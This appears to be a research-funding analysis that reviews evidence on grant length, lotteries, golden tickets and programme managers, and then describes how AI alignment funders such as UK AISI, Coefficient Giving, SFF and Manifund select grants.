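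In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested the idea on 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities. Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. With real money, the experiment would have cost about $3.2 billion. The professors could spend the grant on any research project but couldn't extend the deadline. They then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes that the grant would let them make.

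Myers and Tham estimated how each choice varied with the logarithms of the grant's length and amount. The table below converts their estimates into the effect of doubling the length or the amount.

| Change in research | Professors choosing it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
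| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 points | −1.1 points |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 points | −0.2 points |

The clearest result is that professors with longer or larger grants felt less need to hurry. Larger grants also encouraged them to expand existing projects. Only these effects remain statistically significant after correcting for the ten comparisons in the table.

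Longer grants had no detectable effect on risk-taking across the whole sample, but the effect differed between professors with and without tenure. Myers and Tham used a machine-learning method to search for groups that responded differently, and tenure was the best predictor of whether a longer grant encouraged risk. Making a grant 2.7 times as long (one unit on a log scale) had an effect about ten percentage points larger for tenured professors than for the others. Since 59 percent of the sample had tenure and the average effect was close to zero, doubling the length would raise the share choosing riskier projects by roughly four points among tenured professors and lower it by about three points among the others, though that fall could easily be due to chance.

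This fits Manso's theory if a researcher's horizon depends on more than the grant. A professor who faces a tenure decision in two years still needs results in two years, even with a ten-year grant. It also suggests why the HHMI investigators might have responded well to long appointments, since most probably had tenure or could expect it. But Myers and Tham couldn't assign tenure at random, and tenured professors also have more experience and better reputations, so job security may not be the reason they responded. Alignment researchers who live on one fellowship after another don't have tenure and often don't have an established reputation, so a longer grant alone might do little to make their work bolder.

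Smaller grants seemed to favour new topics. Cutting a grant from $2 million to $100,000 would raise the share of professors choosing less familiar projects by an estimated five percentage points. Myers and Tham suggest that new work depends on scarce people, such as a postdoc with the right skills. A small grant is enough to try out an idea, but a large one is hard to spend until those people arrive. The wording of the question may also explain the result. A professor with $100,000 can't expand an existing project much, so a new topic may make the list of two because a better option is no longer available. After correction for multiple comparisons, a result this strong would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time, so it is only weak evidence that a funder should offer many small exploratory grants.

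All these effects are even smaller for realistic changes, since funders rarely double the length of a grant. Myers and Tham calculate that changes of 15 to 30 percent would shift any of the five choices by only one or two percentage points. They give the example of a programme NIH started in 2015, whose grants are about 30 percent longer and 15 percent smaller than its standard ones. They estimate that switching a scientist between the two would change the chance of choosing a given strategy by about one percentage point.

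### What an extra year is worth

Myers and Tham then told the same professors the amount and length of a short grant and the length of a longer one, and asked what amount would make the longer grant equally attractive. On average, the professors valued $607,000 over eight years the same as $782,000 over three and a half.

To turn these answers into a price for time, Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant to a researcher is

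*v* = *α* × *A*^*γ* × *D*^(1 − *γ*),

where *A* is the total amount in dollars and *D* is the length in years. The number *α* measures how much a given researcher values grants in general, and it cancels out when the same person compares two of them. The number *γ* measures how much money matters relative to time. Their estimate was about 0.8, so the formula becomes *A*^0.8 × *D*^0.2. A 1 percent increase in the amount therefore raises the value of a grant by about 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent increase in the length raises it by about 0.2 percent.

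A researcher would give up money for time at a rate of (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (*A* ÷ *D*). For a small extension to a five-year grant of $1 million, that is 0.25 × $200,000, or $50,000 a year. A six-year grant of $1 million × (5/6)^0.25, or about $955,000, would be worth the same as the original, so a whole sixth year is worth about $45,000. An extra year is worth less on a longer grant. On a two-year grant of $1 million, a third year would be worth about $96,000, because spending that much in two years is difficult.

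Researchers may still care about security despite this result, because an extra year in the experiment brought no extra money, only more time to spend the same total. By the same formula, a sixth year that came with another $200,000 would be worth far more, as much as adding about $256,000 to the five-year grant. Most professors also draw a salary from their university, and those in the sample expected to raise an average of $549,000 from other sources over the next five years. Someone whose rent depends on the grant would probably value another year of pay much more.

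Not everyone valued time equally. Myers and Tham divided the professors into five groups by age, attitude to risk, equipment needs and other traits that their theory linked to a preference for money. The price of an extra year ranged from about $44,000 in one group to $71,000 in another. More cautious researchers were willing to give up more money for time. This could be awkward for a funder that offers long, modest grants in the hope of attracting bold people, since the offer may appeal most to cautious ones. (A cautious person with a secure grant may still do bolder work than they would have done otherwise.)

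Scientists had mixed reactions to NIH's longer, smaller grants. Some said they were happy to give up money for stability and the freedom to follow new directions, while others feared they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. Their evidence about what winners do is better than their evidence about who applies, because they measured differences in what researchers want, but nobody in the survey actually chose whether to apply for a grant.

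### Scientists who say they would change a lot

Another survey seems to contradict the finding that grant terms hardly matter. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants, an emergency fund for Covid research. Scientists could apply in under half an hour and initially got a decision within 48 hours. The fund made more than 260 grants that year, and the founders later surveyed the recipients.

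They published the results in 2021 in *what we learned doing fast grants*, an article for the venture capital firm a16z. Of the respondents, 78 percent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. In that case, 81 percent said their programmes would become more ambitious, 62 percent said they would work outside their usual field, and 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

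A news report, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), gives a figure of 81 respondents to this question and describes it differently, as being about "unconstrained, permanent funding". The difference matters because permanent funding, unlike free use of an existing grant, would remove the fear of losing the next grant.

Even so, the two surveys can both be right. Myers and Tham let every professor spend the imaginary grant on any project, so they compared unrestricted grants of different sizes and lengths but didn't test the effect of removing restrictions. If 78 percent of scientists would do bolder work with any money they could spend freely, whether it lasted three years or six, then the Fast Grants survey would find 78 percent and Myers and Tham would find no effect of length. In their experiment, 53 percent of professors put riskier projects among their top two changes.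 Nobody got a restricted grant or no grant, so we can't tell how much of that 53 percent came from the freedom to choose.

The surveys also asked about different shares of a scientist's funding. Fast Grants asked about all of it, while Myers and Tham added one grant to a professor's existing funding and left the other funders, the university and the journals unchanged. A scientist might use unrestricted money for a long shot but see no reason to change plans because one grant among several lasts two years longer.

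The respondents differed too. Fast Grants chose lab heads who were already working on Covid, many of them at leading universities. People with more good ideas than their grants let them pursue will gain most from freedom, and a fund that looks for promising projects will find many such people. The respondents had also just received money from a scheme whose founders openly criticized the usual system, which may have encouraged them to criticize it.

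For a funder, lengthening a grant and loosening its conditions are different choices. The Fast Grants survey is a weak reason to try loosening conditions, because it had no comparison group and respondents were predicting their own behaviour under conditions that few of them had experienced.

### From intentions to actions

Scientists like to think of themselves as bold, and they can say so in a survey without having to act on it. Any exaggeration inflates the Fast Grants figure of 78 percent. Myers and Tham have some protection against this because they compared groups. If professors overstate their appetite for risk by the same amount whatever grant they see, the exaggeration cancels out when long grants are compared with short ones. Each professor also saw only one grant in that part of the survey, so they couldn't easily guess that longer grants were supposed to make them take more risks.

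Researchers have other ways to check stated preferences. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), a survey of what scientists would give up for more funding or time, also asked how much they would pay for fast internet at home. A person's need for internet should have little to do with their need for grants, so if the people who offer a lot for one also offer a lot for the other, some of them probably overstate what they would pay for anything. This check can detect people who are careless with numbers, but not those who report honestly what they would pay and overestimate their own willingness to take risks.

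Myers and Tham compared some respondents' reported salaries with public records and found that they mostly matched. That suggests people took the survey seriously, but reporting a salary they can look up is easier than judging what they would do in a hypothetical situation. In the Fast Grants founders' survey, 64 percent of respondents said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, yet the founders thought it quite possible that most of them would eventually have found the money elsewhere. If people are unreliable about what they would have done last year, they are unlikely to be better at predicting what they would do with a ten-year grant.

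Few of the people invited to these experiments took part. Only 3.3 percent of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, and the rates were 9.2 percent for Carson and colleagues and between 4.5 and 7.7 percent for Gallo and Schmaling. Myers and Tham randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which let them adjust for differences between people who answered readily and people who needed persuading. The adjustment hardly changed their estimate of the price of time. But this method cannot correct for the absence of scientists who would have ignored any number of emails, and very busy people may well want different things from a grant.

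A survey of scientists' intentions also doesn't capture the obstacles to acting on them. A professor who plans to use a long grant for something risky still has students who need papers and collaborators who want to continue the old project. The risky idea may turn out to be bad once somebody works out the details. A funder could learn how closely new grantees follow their plans by recording what they intend to do and checking two years later what they are working on.

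## Tests of lotteries, golden tickets and programme managers

Whether a proposal wins a grant depends partly on which reviewers read it. Wang (2026) gathers evidence on the size of this effect in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. In Australia, Graves and colleagues resampled reviewers' scores for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59 percent would sometimes have lost with other reviewers. Only about 250 applications, or 9 percent of the total, won every time. In a competition that Mayo and colleagues studied, even the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which two reviewers scored it.

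Discussing proposals doesn't reliably make separate panels agree more. Fogelholm and colleagues had two randomly formed panels score the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' scores beforehand. Pier and colleagues found that discussion made scores within a panel more similar but increased the differences between panels.

### What noise means near the funding line

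Suppose four reviewers score each proposal, and each reviewer's score typically misses the proposal's true quality by one point. The panel's mean score is then typically off by half a point. If two proposals have true scores of 7.0 and 6.8, the worse one will get the higher mean about 39 percent of the time. If the true scores are 7.0 and 5.0, this will happen about one time in 400. To rank the close pair correctly 95 percent of the time, the funder would need about 135 reviewers for each proposal.

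A panel can therefore be good at removing weak proposals but poor at ranking the good ones, and *Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) summarizes the evidence this way. The funding line usually falls among the good proposals. When an American stimulus law briefly gave extra money to the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, the institute funded 165 grants that would normally have missed the line. Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citations per dollar between these and 458 grants that had met it.

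Noisy scores alone don't justify a lottery, because drawing lots discards the information the scores still contain. In the close pair above, choosing by panel mean selects the better proposal 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The better arguments for a lottery concern bias and workload. If reviewers share a dislike of novelty, a draw still gives an unpopular proposal the same chance as a popular one once both have passed the threshold. A draw also spares reviewers the work of ranking proposals they can't tell apart, and it creates a randomized experiment because the winners and losers differ only by luck.

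### Partial lotteries in practice

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants since 2013. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants submit six anonymous pages and ask for NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000 at the time) for up to two years. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea could transform its field and whether it is viable. Applications with at least two yes votes enter a pool, and a spreadsheet assigns them random numbers. The council thought that high-risk ideas, whose results are hard to predict, might be difficult or even inappropriate to compare and score.

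The lottery has decided fewer applications than its fame suggests. Between 2013 and 2019, the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, and the lottery rejected only 30 of the remaining 86. In 2016 and 2018, every application that passed the panel won a grant. Panels of three people voting yes or no made most of the decisions, so a shared dislike of strange ideas could still keep those ideas from being funded.

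Eligibility rules can also exclude unconventional ideas before the draw. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), assessors no longer meet to discuss applications, and a majority must agree that an application meets three criteria before it can enter the pool. The guidelines also exclude basic research on biological mechanisms unless applicants show how it could improve health or the health system.

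Liu and colleagues surveyed the applicants, and 39 percent replied. Of these, 63 percent accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 percent didn't. One respondent asked, "Why not just use the rank?" Support was much higher among winners (78 percent) than among people the panels had rejected (44 percent). Seventy-five percent said the draw made no difference to the time they spent on proposals, although advocates of lotteries had hoped applicants would waste less. Applicants still had to convince a panel first. Most also said the draw didn't change how they approached the application, so there is little sign that the draw itself made them bolder. The survey can't show whether the draw attracted people who would otherwise not have applied.

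Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used the New Zealand draw as an experiment. They followed 88 researchers who had passed the panel, for an average of 3.8 years each. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers and collected citations at 1.06 times the rate. The plausible range for publications ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so a grant might have cut output by a third or raised it by more than a third. Philip Clarke, a co-author, calls the results inconclusive in a summary by HERC, his health economics centre at Oxford. A larger trial of this kind would still measure only how the money affects researchers who pass the panel. A funder would have to compare projects chosen by lottery with projects chosen by a panel to find out whether a lottery chooses better.

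Switzerland's approach uses more of what the reviewers know. Heyard and colleagues reanalysed scores from the Swiss National Science Foundation with a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is. They propose funding the proposals clearly above the funding line, rejecting those clearly below it, and drawing lots only among those whose ranking is too uncertain to justify a sharp cutoff. This discards very little information, but it changes few decisions, and a neglected agenda that reviewers consistently mark down will be rejected without entering the draw.

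### What the Austrian lottery changed

The fullest recent data come from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which offers up to €175,000 for two years and by 2025 had made 107 grants from 1,135 applications. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) evaluated it for the fund in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous proposal, and an international jury then reviews the most promising. The jury picks some proposals to fund outright and calls others worthy of funding. The board then chooses about the same number of winners from the second group by lottery, and no winner learns whether the jury or the lottery chose them.

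Vingre and colleagues found that the 1000 Ideas grants had no clear advantage over the fund's ordinary project grants in average citations, but their results were more spread out, as one would expect from riskier work. After adjusting for researchers' earlier records and other factors, the standard deviation of citation impact was 3.01 for 1000 Ideas winners and 2.45 for ordinary grant winners. Vingre and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the funding, partly because the difference between unsuccessful applicants to the two programmes wasn't statistically significant. But those applicants' figures were 2.97 and 2.52, almost the same gap, so the programme seems mainly to have attracted people whose work already varied more.

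They also conclude that the lottery favours novelty. Among proposals in the draw, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the disruptiveness of an applicant's past work raised the chance of funding by 53 percentage points. A fair draw can stop a panel from favouring highly cited applicants, but it can't favour disruptive ones, because everyone in the pool has the same chance. The estimate probably reflects luck in a small sample, and Vingre and colleagues call these results only indicative because so few proposals reached the draw. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre nevertheless repeats the claim that the lottery changes what gets funded.

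The jury may have been more willing to back risky ideas than a typical panel. Of the applicants who won outright, 57 percent strongly agreed that their idea had been risky, with a significant chance of failure, compared with 46 percent of those who entered the draw and 40 percent of those the reviewers rejected. This evidence is weak because the first two groups contained only 30 and 39 people, and some knew by then how their projects had gone. If the pattern holds up, telling a jury to look for risk could matter more than drawing lots afterwards.

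The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used a lottery for a different purpose, to reduce the amount reviewers had to read as its Villum Experiment programme grew more popular. In 2025 it asked for short expressions of interest, received 1,207, and drew 350 at random before anyone had judged them. Only those 350 applicants could submit a full proposal, and 52 projects won grants (Svennevig, 2025, *Villum Experiment Grants Awarded to Two NAT Researchers*). The draw saved more than 800 people from writing a full proposal. But it was as likely to remove the best idea as the worst, which is a serious drawback in a field where only a few people may be pursuing a given agenda.

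### Golden tickets

Villum Experiment is also the best-known user of golden tickets, which it calls decisive votes. Its reviewers read anonymous proposals and score them without conferring. Each reviewer can give one decisive vote to a proposal they think deserves the highest priority. The foundation takes these votes into account when it ranks the proposals, then checks the leading applicants' CVs for expertise. According to an older description by the foundation, a reviewer could "flag" one idea, and the board needed strong arguments to reject it.

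*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) explains that a golden ticket is meant to rescue ideas that a reviewer considers exceptional but fears the panel will overlook. Suppose one proposal gets scores of 6, 6, 6 and 6 and another gets 9, 5, 5 and 5. Both average 6, even though the reviewer who gave the 9 may have understood something that the others missed.

The 9 may also be a mistake. If four equally able reviewers make independent errors of about one point, the highest of their scores will be about one point too high on average. A rule that acts on the highest score will mostly reward lucky proposals. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket should help, because a generous reviewer who gives top marks to six proposals has to choose the one that matters most. Many rejected proposals have a supporter who could use a ticket on them. In Swiss data, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at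 least one reviewer who had voted above the funding line.

Nobody has shown that golden tickets pick better projects. Bloch and colleagues (2026) studied Villum Experiment through interviews and surveys, but they asked how grantees perceived risk and didn't compare projects chosen by golden ticket with other projects. *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023) found that grantees enjoyed working under the programme's conditions and considered them less intrusive than those of ordinary grants. Their preference may have little to do with the tickets, since the programme also differs from ordinary grants in other ways.

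It isn't clear how often the tickets have changed a decision. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) analysed 2,041 applications to the programme from 2017 to 2021 and describes funding as depending solely on the ranking of combined scores. That is hard to reconcile with a vote that can override the scores, unless the votes rarely changed the outcome.

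The US National Science Foundation may produce better evidence. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials across the foundation. Wang notes that the proposal does not include an outcome evaluation.

### Programme managers who choose alone

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is an American government agency that funds ambitious energy technology. Outside experts review its proposals, but a programme director can override their average score. Directors have an advantage over the holder of a golden ticket because they can see all the reviews and ask why the reviewers disagree. They can also avoid funding several versions of the same idea, which a panel that scores proposals one at a time can't easily do.

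Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that ARPA-E's directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers and proposals that reviewers called creative. The projects the directors chose showed no significant loss in short-term performance. This is the closest thing to a real test of funding proposals that reviewers disagree about, because officials spent real money and the projects were tracked afterwards.

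The study may have found no significant loss because there was none or because it couldn't detect one. Short-term performance is also a poor measure of long shots, which might look bad for years before one of them succeeds. Directors supervise projects as well as choosing them, so good management could have made up for bad choices. A foundation that copies the arrangement depends heavily on whom it hires. A director who distrusts mathematical approaches to alignment could shut them out of a whole programme, while one hostile reviewer on a panel would only lower their average score.

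### Rejected papers as a test of golden tickets

Wang tested the idea behind golden tickets on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The data on rejected papers are useful because golden tickets fund proposals that would otherwise be rejected, and most studies of grant review can only follow the winners.

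The main analysis covers 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020. Wang imagined that it had a few extra places each year, equal to 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the number it had accepted, and filled them from the rejected papers using four rules:

- **Panel mean:** take the papers with the highest average scores.
- **Highest score:** take the papers with the best single score, whatever the others were.
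- **Score variance:** take the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- **Minority support:** take the papers with the largest gap between the best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers.

Minority support is a proxy for a golden ticket, because a large gap means one reviewer was much keener than the others. Wang then ranked each paper by its citations over about two years, relative to other submissions from the same year. A paper at the 60th percentile had more citations than about 60 percent of them. The table below compares each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers.

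| Rule | Gain over a lottery, 1% extra places | 2% | 5% | 10% | 95% interval at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +10.7 points | +8.3 | +7.0 | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score | +9.2 points | +8.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Score variance | +0.7 points | +1.7 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | +3.8 points | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

A conference with 10 percent extra places would have got more citations by giving them to the runners-up by panel mean than to papers with minority support, meaning one enthusiastic supporter. The runners-up ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). The gap was 12.15 points when Wang counted citations over three years and used only papers from 2022 or earlier.

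Minority support did about as well as the lottery, though the results don't show that the two were exactly equal. Wang treats two rules as equivalent if the plausible difference between them is less than five percentile points in either direction. The comparison met that standard with 10 percent extra places but not with 5 percent, and it would have failed with a three-point margin. Wang also chose the margin after seeing preliminary results.

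The highest-score rule did well because a paper with one very good score usually has a good average too. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the rule's advantage disappeared. Another check paired papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers, where only one had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the papers with such a supporter ranked only 0.17 points higher, a difference chance could easily explain.

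Score variance, a measure of general disagreement, beat minority support, a measure of lone enthusiasm, by 3.02 points. Variance didn't clearly beat the lottery over the whole period, but it did in some of the other samples, including the one with three years of citations. Wang calls this result exploratory, and variance still did worse than the panel mean.

Wang could find no citation record for about 30 percent of the rejected papers, including 45 percent of those from 2023. The panel mean stayed well ahead whether Wang gave these papers the lowest rank, the average rank or the rank of a paper with no citations. But these ranks are only assumptions, and the conclusion could be wrong if the papers without records include most of those that a lone supporter was right about.

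### What citations to conference papers can settle

The biggest gap in Wang's test is that it measures average results. Wang doesn't report how often each rule found one of the very best papers, and acknowledges that a golden ticket could find more of them without raising the average. If one rule picks 99 papers at the 40th percentile and one that transforms the field and ranks at the 100th, their average is 40.6. A rule that picks 100 papers at the 48th percentile scores much higher. Percentiles also hide how large a success is, because a paper can't rank above the 100th however many people cite it.

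One could count the top papers in Wang's data, but the result would be uncertain. With 10 percent extra places, selecting by minority support yielded 686 papers, of which 455 had citation data. If 1 percent of papers chosen by lottery were major successes and golden tickets doubled that rate, the 455 papers would include about nine major successes instead of four or five. A standard statistical test would miss a difference of that size nearly half the time.

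Using citations to measure success also favours selection by the panel's mean score. A paper gets a high mean when several reviewers like it and many citations when other researchers find it useful, so both measures partly reflect how well the work fits what researchers in the field already care about. This puts neglected agendas at a disadvantage, and counting citations for only two years also puts novel work at a disadvantage.

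ICLR's reviewers were also judging finished papers rather than proposals. They could see the results, so less was left for one insightful reviewer to guess. A rejected paper can still appear online or at another conference, but rejecting a proposal may mean that nobody does the work. The reviewers also had no real golden ticket to use. They could give a high score without giving anything up, and Wang couldn't tell a habitually generous reviewer from one who had found something special. Reviewers may also have changed their scores after discussion, which could have hidden some early enthusiasm.

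For these reasons, the result doesn't settle whether golden tickets work, but it is still relevant. Supporters of tickets claim that a lone enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the average score doesn't reflect. The largest relevant sample, from a field close to alignment, showed no sign of this in average citations. Supporters now have to show that this knowledge appears elsewhere, either in the rare top results or in the choices reviewers make when they can back only one proposal.

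The result is weaker evidence about partial lotteries. Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, including the bad ones, while the Swiss proposal would limit the draw to those near the cutoff. The panel mean can easily beat a lottery that includes bad papers but have almost no advantage over one limited to close cases.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

A funder that has money for a few more projects and wants solid, useful results should fund the next ones in the ranking. Wang's results support this, and the American stimulus grants suggest that projects just below the funding cutoff are worth funding. This also requires no further review, because the projects have already been scored.

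Partial lotteries are most useful for choosing among proposals that reviewers can't rank, and for measuring the effect of a grant. Applicants mostly accept them for small, exploratory grants. No study has shown that a lottery leads to bolder or better research than a panel given the same instructions, so a funder whose panel dislikes an agenda should first change the panel or the criteria.

For contested proposals, the evidence for programme managers is better than the evidence for golden tickets. Goldstein and Kearney observed programme managers making real funding choices and found that they favoured creative proposals and those that divided reviewers, but the study couldn't follow the projects for long. We don't know whether those choices produce more breakthroughs.

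Golden tickets remain a reasonable gamble on rare successes if the funder keeps them few. The number of tickets usually grows with the number of reviewers, not with the budget. If 20 reviewers have one each and the programme can fund only 50 projects, tickets could take 40 percent of the money. A funder could test whether tickets work by asking every reviewer to name a ticket choice, funding a random half of those choices, and funding the same number of runners-up from the ordinary ranking. Following all the proposals, including the unfunded ones, would show what effect the funding had and whether the ticket choices or the ranking found better projects. A single small funder would probably see too few major successes to be sure, so several would need to run the same test and pool their results.

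## How alignment funders choose now

A few funders provide most alignment grants, and they choose what to fund in different ways. UK AISI's Alignment Project uses a panel of reviewers. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, lets its staff decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, divides it among outside experts called recommenders to allocate. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives experts called regrantors individual budgets to grant. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, hires programme directors to design whole programmes and choose the teams.

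| Programme | Size of a grant | Who decides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1 million | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | A similar programme in 2026 is unlikely |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | Staff | No set rule for renewal |
| SFF, 2025 round | $16,000 to $2 million | Twelve recommenders and the funder | Grantees apply again, to different recommenders |
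| Manifund regrantors, 2025 | Up to $200,000 | One regrantor | Any regrantor can give more |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million across all teams | A programme director | No set rule for renewal |

### A government panel

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about 7.5 percent of all applicants. About 94 percent of the rejections came at the first stage, where an unusual idea had to get through a quick assessment of feasibility and team capability as well as innovation.

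The winners are still a varied group. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make a model's behaviour easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Many of these people can use skills they already have, and Myers's results suggest this is the cheapest way to bring scientists into a new subject. UK AISI also offers grantees an alignment researcher to discuss their work with.

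The institute has been less good at giving researchers funding they can plan around. When it announced the awards, it promised to open a second round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Someone who had turned down safer work to apply in the summer would have had no second round to apply to.

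### Decisions by a foundation's staff

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. Applicants first submitted a 300-word initial application, and the foundation aimed to decide within about two months. It expected individual projects to last between six months and two years, which is short for someone starting a new agenda. New academic labs and research organisations could ask for broader support.

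The call marked eight areas with a star as favourites. Nearly all of them involved experiments on current language models, such as finding inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. A dagger warned applicants of a high bar in three other areas: model designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. (A companion guide from Open Philanthropy (2025) left the dagger off the moonshots, so applicants who read both got mixed messages.)

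The foundation acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It also argued that many current safety techniques would probably fail on much more capable systems, and that fixing this would take fundamental research. So it set a high bar for some of the work it had argued was needed. These positions can be consistent, since a funder can believe that a problem is important and that most proposals for solving it will be bad.

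Since then the foundation has become faster and more willing to make very large grants. A typical proposal to Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This gives one enthusiastic grantmaker nearly as much power as a programme director at ARPA-E. Coefficient Giving approved its first grant for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Organisations that have already impressed the staff can also get long commitments. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received a three-year renewal worth $68 million, more than double what it had received over the previous four years.

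Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, while the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Neither condition requires early research results, so the grant is fairly tolerant of failure, at least on paper.

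Resolution describes its plan as a set of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". Success in any one would give developers more confidence, before they train a superintelligent system, that it will behave as intended. The bets share management and, for now, a single funder, and Resolution expects AI to automate much of the work on all of them. If that expectation is wrong, all of them will suffer. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, whose 60 separate teams are less likely to fail together.

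### Recommenders with their own budgets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process and describes it in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Recommenders estimate the value of giving each applicant a first sum of money, then a further sum, and so on. The funder similarly estimates the value of trusting each recommender. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever they value most at that point. They discuss the results and revise their estimates before the funder settles the final amounts.

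A proposal that only one recommender likes would do badly if a panel averaged its scores, but in the S-Process that recommender can fund it on an early turn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) states that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that everyone is excited to fund. This is close to a golden ticket, except that the recommender has to give up funding something else.

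SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025. It divided its twelve recommenders into a main track and two smaller tracks, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. Of the 88 grants it listed, 33 came from only one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.6 million, 97 percent of it from the Freedom Track. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, got $1.0 million, 99 percent of it from the same track. The recommenders disagreed less than these figures suggest, because a project that one track has already funded needs less from the others. SFF also made most of both sums conditional on matching donations from other people, so one track couldn't fully fund a project that nobody else would support.

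Grantees have a lot of freedom but little security. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives nearly all its money as general support, so an organisation can drop a failing line of research without asking permission. But past grantees must apply again in each round (SFF, 2026), and the recommenders change every time. A round takes six to eight months. Independent researchers must also find a charity to receive the money for them. HHMI investigators had similar freedom, but they could also expect at least one renewal.

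Applicants who can't wait six months can get a faster Speculation Grant. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Approval from any one of them also makes the applicant eligible for the main round, so an unusual proposal has many chances to find a first supporter.

The process can be unpredictable. In the 2026 round, SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the track recommended $31.2 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted to delays and confusion, and that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

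### Regrantors and programme directors

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total and about $15,000 each on average. Regrantors act alone and often publish their reasons. Thomas Larsen funded work on two subjects that a panel might well have found too strange. He gave $40,000 to a project on "standalone world-models" that no other regrantor supported. He and two others gave $80,000 for work on acausal interactions, in which AI systems take account of how other agents will reason even though they can't communicate with them. Larsen wrote that he had asked several people he trusted about the second team.

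Regrantors don't always use their freedom this way. The eight best-funded projects in 2025 received more than half of the roughly $2 million distributed, and most weren't technical research. They included a strategy institute, a blogging fellowship and a feature film. Marius Hobbhahn had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers, but he gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a conference venue and online forums.

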